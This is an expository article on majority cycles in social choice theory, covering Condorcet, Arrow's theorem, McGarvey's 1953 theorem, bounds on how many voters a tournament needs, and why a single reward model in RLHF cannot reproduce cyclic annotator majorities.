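# Majority cycles, McGarvey's theorem and what one reward model can represent

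## Majority cycles from Condorcet to Arrow

A majority cycle occurs when a group compares options two at a time by majority vote, and most members prefer a to b, most prefer b to c, and most prefer c to a. This can happen even when every member has a consistent ranking. Cycles are among the oldest problems of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. The theory developed around elections and committees, but it is now also relevant to language models, because developers train them on the judgements of many people who disagree and have to turn those judgements into a single standard.

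Three voters and three alternatives are enough to show a cycle. (An alternative is anything people rank, such as a candidate, a bill or one of several answers to the same question.) Suppose the first voter ranks the alternatives a, b, c from best to worst, the second ranks them b, c, a, and the third c, a, b. Such a list of rankings, one for each voter, is a *profile*. The first and third voters prefer a to b, the first and second prefer b to c, and the second and third prefer c to a. So a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. The *majority tournament* of the profile records only who won each pair. With an odd number of voters no pair can tie, so the tournament has one *arc* per pair, written $a \to b$ when a beats b. The *margin* of an arc is the number of voters who favour the winner minus the number who favour the loser, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for all three arcs here.

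An alternative that beats every other one is a *Condorcet winner*. This profile has none, since a loses to c, b loses to a and c loses to b. These results form a *Condorcet cycle*, $a \to b \to c \to a$. A different pair of people supports each arc, and each person agrees with exactly two of the three arcs, so three people with consistent preferences produce an inconsistent majority. Schwartz, in *Cycles and Social Choice*, describes the practical problem as instability, meaning that whatever the group picks, some of its members have the power to replace it with something they prefer.

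### Condorcet's sixty voters

Pairwise voting is much older than the discovery that it can produce cycles. The Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull (c. 1232–1315) wrote three texts on elections, with religious communities in mind. According to *Precursors to Public Choice* (McLean, 2019), all three are based on comparing every pair of candidates and electing whoever wins the most comparisons. The Marquis de Condorcet, permanent secretary of the French Royal Academy of Sciences, came to pairwise comparison in 1785 because he objected to ordinary elections, in which each voter names one favourite. He wanted voters to rank all the candidates, so that every ballot would show which candidate the voter preferred in each pair.

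Condorcet's first example of a cycle, quoted in translation in Barnett's *The French Connection*, has 60 voters. A is the favourite of 23, B of 19 and C of 18, so A would win an ordinary election. He then supposed how the voters in each group rank the other two candidates, which gives the following profile.

| Ranking | Voters | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 23 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
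| B, C, A | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 60 | 33 | 42 | 35 |

Among the sixty voters, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. Fifty of the voters hold one of the three rankings from the small example above.

Condorcet also counted the contradictions that could arise. With n candidates there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and either candidate can win each, which makes $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ conceivable sets of results. Only $n! = n(n-1)\cdots 2$ of them agree with a ranking. That is 6 out of 8 for three candidates, 24 out of 64 for four, and 120 out of 1,024 for five, where nearly nine in ten are contradictory. These counts don't show how often real voters would produce contradictory results.

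Condorcet still trusted pairwise voting. He took a contradiction as a sign of uncertainty among the voters, and resolved it by striking out the result with the smallest majority, then the next smallest, until the remaining results were consistent. In the example, A's narrow win over B is struck out first. That leaves B above C and C above A, so B is elected. The instruction is hard to follow with more candidates, and Condorcet gave no example to clarify it. Barnett reports that the economist H. P. Young, in 1988, interpreted the procedure as a search for the ranking most likely to be correct. This interpretation treats voters as fallible judges of a question that has a right answer, so they disagree because some of them are mistaken.

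### When majorities agree with a ranking

Two facts about tournaments come up wherever cycles do, and both are short to prove.

A tournament agrees with a ranking if every arc runs from a higher alternative to a lower one, and it agrees with an assignment of scores if the winner of every pair has the higher score. A tournament agrees with some ranking exactly when it contains no cycle. If every arc runs from higher to lower, following the arcs never leads back to the start. Conversely, if a tournament has no cycle, some alternative must be unbeaten. Otherwise, one could start anywhere and keep stepping to an alternative that beats the current one. Since there are only finitely many alternatives, this walk would eventually revisit one, and the loop, read backwards, would be a cycle. We can therefore rank the unbeaten alternative first, delete it, and repeat with the rest, which still contains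 no cycle. The order of deletion is a ranking that agrees with the tournament.

A ranking that agrees with a tournament can be turned into scores by giving 1 point to last place, 2 to the next and so on up, so that the winner of every pair has the higher score. Scores that agree with the tournament can be turned back into a ranking that agrees with it by sorting the alternatives by score. A tournament therefore has no cycle exactly when it agrees with a ranking, and exactly when it agrees with a set of scores. Only one ranking fits such a tournament, but infinitely many sets of scores do, because only their order matters here.

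Second, a tournament with a cycle of any length has a cycle of three. Let $v_1 \to v_2 \to \dots \to v_k \to v_1$ be a shortest cycle, and suppose k is at least 4. If $v_3$ beats $v_1$, then $v_1 \to v_2 \to v_3 \to v_1$ is a cycle of three. If $v_1$ beats $v_3$, then skipping $v_2$ gives a cycle one step shorter. Either way the original cycle was not the shortest, so k must be 3. (It cannot be 2, because a pair has only one arc.) It is therefore enough to check a tournament's triples to find out whether it has a cycle.

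The proof needs a result for every pair. Citing J. W. Moon's 1968 work, Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) point out in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* that a network in which some pairs have no arc between them can have long cycles but no cycle of three. For example, if a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a, but nobody has compared a with c or b with d, the four form a cycle but no three of them do.

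Suppose $a \to b \to c \to a$. More than half the voters rank a above b, and more than half rank b above c. These two majorities must share at least one voter, who ranks a above b above c. By the same argument, some voter ranks b above c above a, and another ranks c above a above b. So every majority cycle, in an electorate of any size, includes voters with all three of Condorcet's rankings. Feld and Grofman call this result well known in *Partial single-peakedness* and refer to Amartya Sen's work of 1966.

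### Black, Arrow and the impossibility theorem

Condorcet's discovery had a few French and Swiss readers and was then forgotten. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered it in the 1870s, when his college was electing fellows and arguing about architecture, and he introduced the word "cycle". He seems to have made the discovery independently. McLean reports that when the economist Duncan Black visited Dodgson's college in the late 1940s, he found the volume containing the earlier French work on elections in the library with its pages still uncut.

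Black (1987) recalls in *The Theory of Committees and Elections*, first published in 1958, that when he made an early attempt to publish on the subject in 1947, he too "did not even know that it had a history". In 1948 he published a condition under which cycles cannot occur. Suppose the alternatives lie along a line, as parties do from left to right, and each voter has a favourite point and likes the alternatives less the farther they lie from it on either side. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. No voter then ranks the middle one of any three alternatives last. Condorcet's three voters each put a different alternative last, so a group of single-peaked voters cannot include all three of their rankings, which a cycle requires.

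Kenneth Arrow, then looking for a subject for his doctorate, worked out the equivalent of Black's result for himself. By the account of the University of Lausanne, he knew nothing of Condorcet and learned only a month later that Black had already printed it. He went on to ask whether some other rule could always do what majority rule sometimes fails to do, namely turn any profile into a collective ordering. His theorem concerns a function that takes the orderings of finitely many voters over at least three alternatives and returns one ordering of the same alternatives. Both the voters' orderings and the collective one may contain ties. The theorem states that no such function meets all four of these conditions:

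1. Unrestricted domain: the function returns an ordering for every possible profile.
2. Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ordering puts x strictly above y.
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective comparison of x and y depends only on how each voter compares x and y. If two profiles match, voter by voter, on that pair, the two collective orderings match on it too.
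4. Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ordering follows on every pair in every profile.

This is the form in general use today. Arrow's 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, used two other conditions in place of weak Pareto. The first is that raising an alternative in someone's ranking must not harm it in the result, and the second is that no collective preference may be fixed in advance regardless of what the voters think. Together with independence, these conditions imply weak Pareto. They also explain why Arrow wrote in 1950 that the methods that survive are "either imposed or dictatorial", a phrase Dourado quotes in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*.

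Condorcet's paradox concerns one rule, pairwise majority, while Arrow's theorem concerns all rules. Pairwise majority respects unanimity, treats each pair separately and has no dictator, but on some profiles it returns a cycle. It therefore fails the requirement in Arrow's framework that the output always be an ordering, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* calls Social Ordering. By Arrow's theorem, any rule that always returns an ordering must break one of the four conditions. The theorem does not determine which tournaments can arise from voters' rankings. David McGarvey settled that question in 1953 by proving that every tournament can.

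A voting rule can violate Arrow's independence condition even when there is no majority cycle, as Condorcet's example from 1788 shows. It has 81 voters and three candidates, Peter, Paul and Jack, and uses the points rule of his rival Jean-Charles de Borda, which gives a candidate one point for each rival placed below him on each ballot. Peter is the Condorcet winner, since he beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21. Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12 and comes first on points, with 109 to Peter's 101. If every voter moves Jack to last place and changes nothing else, Peter has 122 points and Paul 121. The order of the two has flipped although nobody has changed their mind about either of them, which violates independence. Condorcet held that a method which relies on such irrelevant factors "is bound to lead to error". The other possible response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy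 reports for Arrow's conditions in general, is that nobody can reasonably require a procedure to satisfy them all.

### One number for each response

A language model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then commonly train it on human comparisons to make its answers more like the ones people want, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a *reward model* to these choices. This is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for the kind of response annotators tended to choose. (The usual fit, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference between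 their numbers.) The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In this step the reward model replaces the annotators and scores responses they never saw.

For a given prompt, the alternatives are the possible responses. The reward model assigns each response a number, which ranks the responses apart from any exact ties. If the annotators are the three people of the first example, their majorities require $r(a) > r(b)$, $r(b) > r(c)$ and $r(c) > r(a)$. No three numbers satisfy all of these, because the first two inequalities imply $r(a) > r(c)$. Any three different numbers reverse at least one of the majorities, and three equal numbers predict an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one. A bigger network or longer training doesn't help, because the model still outputs a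 single number for each response. A reward model can fully reproduce a majority tournament exactly when the tournament has no cycle.

Halpern and colleagues observe that the standard method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of one underlying truth. Condorcet regarded his sixty voters in much the same way. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, a cycle in the data is an accident of sampling and should fade as more annotators judge the same responses. But suppose a third of all annotators hold each of the rankings abc, bca and cab. Then all three majorities in the cycle are two to one, and the cycle remains however many people the developers ask.

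## McGarvey's theorem of 1953

Condorcet counted the contradictory sets of pairwise results but left open how many of them a group of consistent voters could produce. In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, published in *Econometrica*, McGarvey (1953) proved that such voters can produce all of them. Ten alternatives have about 35 trillion possible tournaments, and only 3.6 million of these agree with a ranking, but every one of the 35 trillion is the majority tournament of some profile.

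McGarvey's theorem is that for any choice of a winner in each pair of n alternatives, there is a profile of n(n−1) rankings, none containing ties, whose majority winner in each pair is the chosen one.

### Two rankings for each arc

The proof builds the profile one arc at a time. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, a handbook chapter on choosing winners from majority results, give it in the following form. Take an arc $a \to b$ and list the other n−2 alternatives in any order, as $x_1, \dots, x_{n-2}$. Add two voters with the rankings

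$$a,\ b,\ x_1,\ \dots,\ x_{n-2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_{n-2},\ \dots,\ x_1,\ a,\ b.$$

Both voters rank a above b, so a beats b by two votes. Their votes cancel on every other pair, because one voter ranks a and b above all the x's, the other ranks them below all the x's, and the two voters rank the x's in opposite orders.

Repeating this for all n(n−1)/2 arcs gives a profile of n(n−1) voters. For any arc from a to b, the two voters added for that arc both rank a above b, and the others split evenly. So a beats b with a margin of 2, which completes the proof.

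For the three-cycle $a \to b \to c \to a$, the construction gives six voters. The arc $a \to b$ contributes abc and cab, the arc $b \to c$ contributes bca and abc, and the arc $c \to a$ contributes cab and bca. These are Condorcet's three rankings, each held by two voters, and every arc has a majority of four votes to two.

Four alternatives make a better test, because the pattern can be partly orderly and partly cyclic. Suppose a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. Every arc except $d \to a$ agrees with the ranking a, b, c, d, and $d \to a$ closes the cycle $a \to b \to c \to d \to a$. The twelve rankings are as follows, with the remaining alternatives always listed alphabetically.

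| Arc | Rankings added | Votes for a over b | Votes for d over a |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → b | abcd, dcab | 2 | 1 |
| b → c | bcad, dabc | 1 | 1 |
| c → d | cdab, bacd | 1 | 1 |
| d → a | dabc, cbda | 1 | 2 |
| a → c | acbd, dbac | 1 | 1 |
| b → d | bdac, cabd | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 rankings | 7 | 7 |

So a beats b by seven votes to five, and d beats a by the same margin, although a comes first in the ranking that fits the other five arcs.

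Without the row for $d \to a$, ten voters remain, and they split five to five between a and d because every remaining row gives one vote to each. The other five arcs still hold, by six votes to four. Leaving out the two rankings for a pair therefore makes that pair tie without changing the other results, so the theorem also covers patterns with ties. Such patterns need an even number of voters. A pattern without ties can also come from an odd number because, as Brandt and colleagues point out, adding one voter with any ranking changes each margin of 2 to 1 or 3, which leaves every result the same.

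*Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) describes a variant of the proof that starts with one voter for each of the n! possible rankings, so that every pair ties. Then, for each arc $a \to b$, the voters who rank $b$ first and $a$ second swap those two. Nothing else in their rankings moves, so only the result between $a$ and $b$ changes. For the three-alternative cycle $a \to b \to c \to a$, bac becomes abc, cba becomes bca and acb becomes cab. This again gives Condorcet's three rankings, twice each.

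### Why the constructed majorities are thin

In McGarvey's profile the winner of each pair gets half of the n(n−1) votes plus one, and the loser gets half minus one. The winner's share of the vote is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{n(n-1)},$$

which falls towards one half as alternatives are added.

| Alternatives | Voters | Vote on each pair | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 to 2 | 66.7% |
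| 4 | 12 | 7 to 5 | 58.3% |
| 10 | 90 | 46 to 44 | 51.1% |
| 20 | 380 | 191 to 189 | 50.3% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 4,951 to 4,949 | 50.01% |

With ten alternatives, 88 of the 90 voters cancel out on any given pair and the other two decide it, 46 to 44. If one voter on the winning side switches, the pair ties. The variant with all n! rankings needs over 3.6 million voters and gives the winner the same share, because each arc depends on swaps by (n−2)! of the n! voters.

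The majorities are thin because of McGarvey's method, and the same pattern may be possible with much larger ones. For example, if the chosen tournament agrees with a ranking, 90 voters who all hold that ranking would produce it by 90 to 0 on every pair, while McGarvey's construction produces it by 46 to 44. It is harder to determine how large the majorities can be for patterns with cycles.

The theorem also does not show how likely a pattern is. Its proof starts with a pattern and constructs a single profile of voters' rankings that produces it. Real voters might almost never hold such a mixture of rankings.

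The theorem establishes that majority rule by itself imposes no structure on collective preference. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026) say nearly the same in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*, provided that the number of voters is unrestricted. A developer who finds cycles among annotators' majorities therefore cannot conclude from the cycles alone that any annotator was inconsistent or careless. Knowing that every annotator has a consistent ranking does not rule out any pattern of majorities in advance. Any structure in the majorities has to come from another source, such as a limit on the number of voters or a restriction on their rankings like Black's single-peaked preferences.

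### Other rules and other kinds of voter

McGarvey's theorem assumes simple majority rule and voters who rank the alternatives. The mathematician Gil Kalai asked how much of the theorem depends on either assumption.

Kalai's *Social Indeterminacy* (2004) proves that the theorem extends beyond simple majority to rules under which all alternatives are treated alike, extra support never hurts an alternative, and one side always wins when the voters split into two camps. Weighted voting is an example, provided the weights cannot tie. Kalai's theorem also requires every individual's voting power to be small enough. Some such condition is needed because a dictatorship meets the other requirements, but its collective preference is just the dictator's ranking and never contains a cycle. Nehring and Pivato's *Incoherent majorities* (2010) shows that, in a variety of settings where groups vote on logically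 connected propositions instead of pairs of alternatives, majority voting on each proposition can also yield any possible set of judgements, consistent or not.

Kalai considered voters who pick a winner from every pair of alternatives but need not be consistent, so each voter's choices may contain cycles. He fixed a family of such individual patterns, requiring only that if a pattern belongs to the family, so does every pattern obtained from it by relabelling the alternatives. He asked when majorities of voters with patterns from this family can produce every tournament.

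Shelah's *What Majority Decisions Are Possible* (2009) gives a complete answer. For n alternatives, with n at least 3, the family of permitted patterns generates every tournament exactly when at least one pattern has an alternative that wins more pairs than it loses, or fewer, so that its number of wins differs from (n−1)/2. Rankings meet this condition because the top alternative wins all n−1 of its pairs, so McGarvey's theorem is a special case.

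A family fails when every voter in it is perfectly balanced, meaning that each alternative wins as many pairs as it loses. An alternative's margins against all its rivals, summed over any number of balanced voters, then total zero. No alternative can therefore beat all the others, so the group can never have a Condorcet winner, let alone agree with a ranking. Kalai extended the same sum to sets of alternatives. However the alternatives are split into two sets, the margins between the sets also total zero, so each set must contain an alternative that beats some member of the other.

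The other direction is harder to prove. Shelah's proof uses McGarvey's basic step, which is to find a group of voters who together make x beat y and leave every other pair tied. Relabelling the alternatives then gives such a group for any arc, and combining the groups gives the whole tournament. With rankings, two voters are enough for each group. With a general family, one can take a pattern, keep x and y fixed, and include a voter for every way of relabelling the other n−2 alternatives. Those alternatives then tie with one another, x does equally well against each of them, and y also does equally well against each of them. The last step is to combine such groups so that x and y both tie with the others while x beats y. Shelah treated x's record against the others and y's record against the others as the coordinates of a point in the plane, and showed that a suitable combination exists if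 there is even one imbalance anywhere in the family.

When the number of alternatives is even, (n−1)/2 is not a whole number, so no voter can be perfectly balanced and every family succeeds. For example, voters whose preferences all have the cyclic shape of the four-alternative example, under various relabellings, can be combined in suitable numbers to produce any tournament on four alternatives. This includes tournaments that agree with a ranking, even though none of the voters has a consistent ranking. Consistent individual preferences are therefore not necessary for a consistent majority, and McGarvey's theorem shows that they are not sufficient either.

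The condition about relabelling excludes single-peaked preferences along a fixed line, which have plenty of imbalance but never produce a cycle. The theorem does not apply to them because relabelling the alternatives can turn a single-peaked ranking into one that is not single-peaked on that line. Black's result rules out cycles because the voters share one line. If each voter could have a different line, every ranking would be single-peaked on some line, and every tournament would be possible again.

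### Voters who abstain

Shelah required voters to decide every pair, but Larson, Matteo and Shelah let them leave pairs undecided in *What Majority Decisions Are Possible with Possible Abstaining* (2018). An abstention counts for neither side, and the collective result may contain ties. They again assumed a family closed under relabelling, and found four cases.

| What the voters are like | Collective patterns that can arise |
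|---|---|
| No voter decides any pair | Only the pattern in which every pair ties |
| For every voter, each alternative wins as many pairs as it loses | Those in which every arc lies on a cycle |
| Every voter divides the alternatives into an upper and a lower group, prefers all of the upper to all of the lower, and decides nothing within a group | Those that sort the alternatives into tiers, with ties inside each tier |
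| Any other family | Every pattern, with or without ties |

In the balanced case, an alternative can beat all its rivals but one, provided it loses to that one by a margin large enough to offset its combined margins over the others.

Majorities cannot form a cycle if every voter only sorts the alternatives into an upper and a lower group. A voter who puts x and y in the same group has no effect on that pair, so x beats y exactly when more voters put x in their upper group than put y there. The number of voters who place an alternative in the upper group is therefore a score that fits every majority. If annotators only sorted responses into good and bad, a reward model could always reproduce their majorities, however much they disagreed. Cycles need at least some voters of another kind, such as voters who make finer distinctions. The last row of the table includes families that mix two-group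 voters with balanced ones.

Kalai had also asked how many voters these generalised results require. Larson and colleagues showed that fewer than $16n^3 \cdot n!$ voters are enough for a broad class of families that includes the rankings. With four alternatives this bound is 24,576, while McGarvey's construction for rankings uses twelve voters. Larson and colleagues had no doubt that much tighter bounds exist.

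### Hardness proofs for voting rules

McGarvey's theorem is now a standard tool in the study of how much computation voting rules require, a field that did not exist in 1953. Many rules choose winners using only the majority tournament. Copeland's rule picks the alternatives that win the most pairs, which takes only a simple count. In the four-alternative example, these are a and b, with two wins each. Slater's rule finds the ranking that agrees with as many arcs as possible and elects the top alternative. In the example this is a, because the ranking a, b, c, d disagrees only with $d \to a$ and every other ranking disagrees with more arcs.

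One can check all 24 rankings of four alternatives, but twenty alternatives have about 2.4 quintillion rankings. Three independent proofs, published in 2006 and 2007, showed that finding Slater's winners is NP-hard. If a method could find them in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, then every problem whose solutions are quick to verify could also be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible.

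Those proofs concern tournaments, but they also apply to elections with many voters, where the input is a profile of rankings. Given any tournament, a computer can use McGarvey's construction to quickly write down n(n−1) rankings that produce it. A fast method for elections would therefore give a fast method for tournaments, since one could convert the tournament into rankings and run the method on them. Brandt and colleagues conclude that hardness is the same whether the input is a tournament or a profile.

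Such proofs depend on the freedom to choose every arc. One example concerns the Banks set, another way of choosing winners. Call a set of alternatives orderly if the majorities within it contain no cycle. An alternative belongs to the Banks set if it beats every other member of some orderly set and no alternative outside that set beats every member. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes a proof that encodes a logical puzzle called 3SAT in a tournament. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or not-q or r", and the task is to make every clause true at once.

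The tournament has a candidate $c_0$, an alternative for each of the three terms in every clause, and a spacer between each clause and the next. Every clause and every spacer also has a rival that beats $c_0$. Only the clause's own terms, or the spacer itself, can stop that rival from beating every member of a set headed by $c_0$. An orderly set that puts $c_0$ in the Banks set must therefore contain all the spacers and at least one term from each clause. Earlier terms and spacers beat later ones, except that when two terms contradict each other, as p and not-p do, the later beats the earlier. Two contradictory terms then form a cycle with any spacer between them, so a set containing all three is not orderly. So $c_0$ is in the Banks set exactly when the puzzle has a solution, meaning that one can pick a true term from every clause without contradiction. McGarvey's theorem guarantees that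 some electorate has these majorities, unlikely as they seem.

McGarvey's construction needs more voters as the number of alternatives grows, and even the most economical constructions cannot avoid some growth. A hardness proof that relies on the theorem therefore does not cover cases with few voters and many alternatives, such as combining a handful of search engines' rankings of a great many pages. Bachmeier and colleagues examined the tournaments used in the existing proofs and asked how few voters could produce those particular tournaments. Five voters are enough for a slightly adapted version of the Banks set proof, and seven are enough for the proof for Kemeny's rule, which seeks the ranking with the fewest total pairwise disagreements with the voters.

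## How many rankings a pattern needs

McGarvey's construction uses two rankings for each arc, or n(n−1) rankings for a tournament on n alternatives. Two rankings can settle many arcs at once, as long as no two of those arcs share an alternative. Milans, Schreiber and West (2011), in *Acyclic sets in k-majority tournaments*, use this to give a short proof that 2n−1 rankings are enough for any tournament on n alternatives.

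They arrange the pairs the way a sports league arranges its fixtures, in rounds where each alternative meets at most one other. At most n rounds cover every pair. If the arcs of one round are $u_1 \to v_1, \dots, u_t \to v_t$, that round contributes the rankings

$$u_1, v_1,\ u_2, v_2,\ \dots,\ u_t, v_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad u_t, v_t,\ \dots,\ u_2, v_2,\ u_1, v_1.$$

Any alternatives not used in the round go at the bottom of the first ranking and at the top of the second, in reverse order. Both voters place each u above its v, and they disagree on every other pair. The rounds produce 2n rankings in total, and every arc has a margin of 2, so deleting any one ranking does not change any majority.

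In the earlier example, a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. The three rounds give abcd and cdab, then acbd and bdac, then bcda and dabc. McGarvey's construction used twelve rankings and this one uses six, but three of the six (abcd, bcda and dabc) are enough to produce the same tournament.

Richard Stearns found a construction with n+2 rankings in 1959. For large n, Paul Erdős and Leo Moser improved on this in 1964 by using two rankings to settle a whole block of arcs. A block consists of two sets of alternatives, W and L, such that every member of W beats every member of L. One voter ranks all of W above all of L, and another does the same but reverses the order inside each set. Both support every arc from W to L, and they cancel inside W and inside L. The same two voters can handle many blocks if no two blocks share an alternative.

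Every large tournament contains such blocks. With a million alternatives, each of the 999,990 outside any chosen ten has a record of wins and losses against those ten. Only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ records are possible, so at least 977 alternatives share the same one. They all beat the same members of the ten and lose to the rest, and one of those two groups has at least five members. This gives a block of at least 5 × 977 arcs, or about five per alternative in it, while a round of separate pairs settles only half an arc per alternative. The number of alternatives chosen at the start can grow like log n, because each extra one doubles the number of possible records. Erdős and Moser proved that some constant times n/log n rankings is always enough.

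### A lower bound by counting

No construction can improve on that rate. There are $(n!)^k$ ways to choose a list of k rankings, and each list has at most one majority tournament. Since there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ tournaments, k voters can produce all of them only if

$$(n!)^k \ \ge\ 2^{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k \ \ge\ \frac{n(n-1)}{2\log_2 n!}.$$

Because $\log_2 n!$ is less than $n \log_2 n$, the right-hand side is more than $(n-1)/(2\log_2 n)$. Stearns proved a lower bound of this kind in 1959. Together with Erdős and Moser's result, it fixes the rate of growth at $n/\log n$, up to a constant factor.

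For 100 alternatives there are 4,950 pairs, and $\log_2 100!$ is about 524.8. Dividing the first by the second gives about 9.4, so some tournament needs at least ten rankings. That tournament must need at least 11, because the smallest electorate that produces a given tournament is always odd. As Bachmeier and colleagues explain, every margin in an even electorate is even, so any margin that isn't a tie is at least 2, and one voter can leave without changing any result. For 100 alternatives, McGarvey's construction uses 9,900 rankings, the league fixtures use 199 and Stearns's construction uses 102. The worst tournament needs somewhere between 11 and about 100.

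The same arithmetic shows that a small panel can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible tournaments when the list of alternatives is long. With five voters and 100 alternatives, the fraction is less than one in $10^{700}$.

### Three voters

For small panels, it is more natural to fix the number of voters and increase the number of alternatives. A tournament is *k-inducible* if it is the majority tournament of some k rankings. For odd k, let N(k) be the smallest number of alternatives on which some tournament is not k-inducible. A single voter can't produce a cycle, so N(1) = 3. The counting argument shows that N(k) is finite for every odd k, but the bound it gives is loose. For three voters, it shows only that N(3) ≤ 19, while the actual value is 8.

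David Shepardson and Craig Tovey found the obstruction in 2009. It consists of 20 arcs on eight alternatives:

| Alternative | Beats |
|---|---|
| a | c, d |
| b | d, e |
| c | e, f |
| d | e, f, g |
| e | a, g, h |
| f | a, b, g |
| g | b, c, h |
| h | d, f |

The remaining eight pairs can point in either direction. For three rankings to produce all 20 arcs by majority, each arc needs at least two votes, which makes 40 in total. No ranking agrees with more than 13 of them, so three rankings give the arcs at most 39 votes and cannot produce the pattern.

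Eggermont, Hurkens and Woeginger tested by computer which small tournaments three rankings can produce, in *Realizing Small Tournaments Through Few Permutations* (2013). Their program gives each of three voters a 0-or-1 variable for every ordered pair of alternatives, which is 1 if the voter ranks the first above the second. It forbids cycles of three within each voter's choices, which is enough to make them a ranking, and requires at least two voters to support each arc. There are 456 tournaments on seven alternatives, if those that differ only in the names of the alternatives count as the same, and the program found three rankings for every one. On eight alternatives it found none for 96 of the 6,880 tournaments, and all 96 contain Shepardson and Tovey's 20 arcs. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan have since extended the count to ten and eleven alternatives.

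| Alternatives | Tournaments | Not 3-inducible | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 456 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 6,880 | 96 | 1.4% |
| 9 | 191,536 | 17,674 | 9.2% |
| 10 | 9,733,056 | 2,830,464 | 29.1% |
| 11 | 903,753,248 | 521,128,000 | 57.7% |

Milans and colleagues prove that every tournament three voters can produce on n alternatives contains a set of at least $\sqrt{n}$ alternatives with no cycle among them. By a classical theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres, any two rankings of n alternatives put some $\sqrt{n}$ of them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. If the first two voters rank that set in the same order, they form a majority, so the majorities follow their order. If they rank it in opposite orders, the third voter decides every pair, so the majorities follow the third voter's ranking. With a million alternatives, the set has at least 1,000 members, whereas in almost every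 tournament of that size the largest cycle-free set has at most 39. For five voters, the guaranteed size falls to the fourth root of n.

### Five voters

For five voters, the answer lies between 13 and 22. The bounds come from two preprints by Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* and *Tournaments not inducible by five voters*. They submitted the two together to *Mathematical Social Sciences* in 2026, and neither has passed peer review yet.

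Earlier work had raised the lower end to 11. Bachmeier and colleagues turned the question into a satisfiability (SAT) problem and gave it to a solver, a program that either finds a solution or proves that none exists. Each variable means "voter i ranks a above b", and the clauses require that every voter has a ranking and that a majority supports each arc. The solver found five rankings for every tournament on up to ten alternatives. It also tested 354 majority tournaments from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, whose original electorates range from 4 to 44,000 voters. Five voters could reproduce all of them, including one on 240 alternatives, except for one on 242 that the solver did not finish. Patterns that need many voters evidently aren't common in data of this kind, though most of the 354 tournaments contain no cycle and need only one voter.

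Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan raised the lower bound to 13 by taking each of the roughly 900 million tournaments on 11 alternatives and adding a twelfth alternative in all 2,048 possible ways. Five voters can produce every resulting tournament, and majorities of three to two are always enough.

There were two kinds of upper bound, and for a long time they were very far apart. A counting argument shows that five voters cannot produce every tournament on 41 alternatives, but it doesn't identify one they cannot produce. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan lowered this bound to 38 by counting only tournaments in which the alternatives have nearly equal numbers of wins. Once the number of wins for each alternative is fixed, four of the five rankings determine the tournament. The fifth voter matters only for pairs on which the other four split two to two. The alternative this voter ranks last wins none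 of its tied pairs, so it must already have all the wins it needs. One can find such an alternative, remove it and repeat. Because only four rankings can be chosen freely, five voters can produce fewer of these tournaments, and the counting argument works with fewer alternatives.

Explicit examples of tournaments that five voters cannot produce were harder to find. The smallest in Bachmeier and colleagues' study had more than 600 million alternatives. It relies on a theorem that any tournament produced by five voters has a set of at most 12 alternatives such that every other alternative loses to at least one of them. The example comes from a family of tournaments so evenly balanced that the large ones have no such set.

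### Paley tournaments

That family is the Paley tournaments. The one on seven alternatives, numbered 0 to 6, shows how they work. The squares of 1 to 6 leave remainders of 1, 2 or 4 on division by 7. Let i beat j whenever j − i, counted round the circle of seven, is one of these numbers. So 0 beats 1, 2 and 4, while 1 beats 2, 3 and 5, and so on round the circle. Exactly one of d and −d is always among the three numbers, so every pair has exactly one winner. Each alternative beats three others, and any two of them have exactly one victim in common. Three voters can produce this tournament, with every arc two votes to one:

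$$1,3,5,0,2,4,6 \qquad 2,6,3,0,4,1,5 \qquad 4,5,6,0,1,2,3$$

The same construction works for any prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. With 11 alternatives, three voters are too few. Each of the 55 arcs needs at least two votes, which makes 110 in total, but no ranking agrees with more than 35 arcs, so three rankings supply at most 105. Five voters are enough for 11 alternatives, and also for 19.

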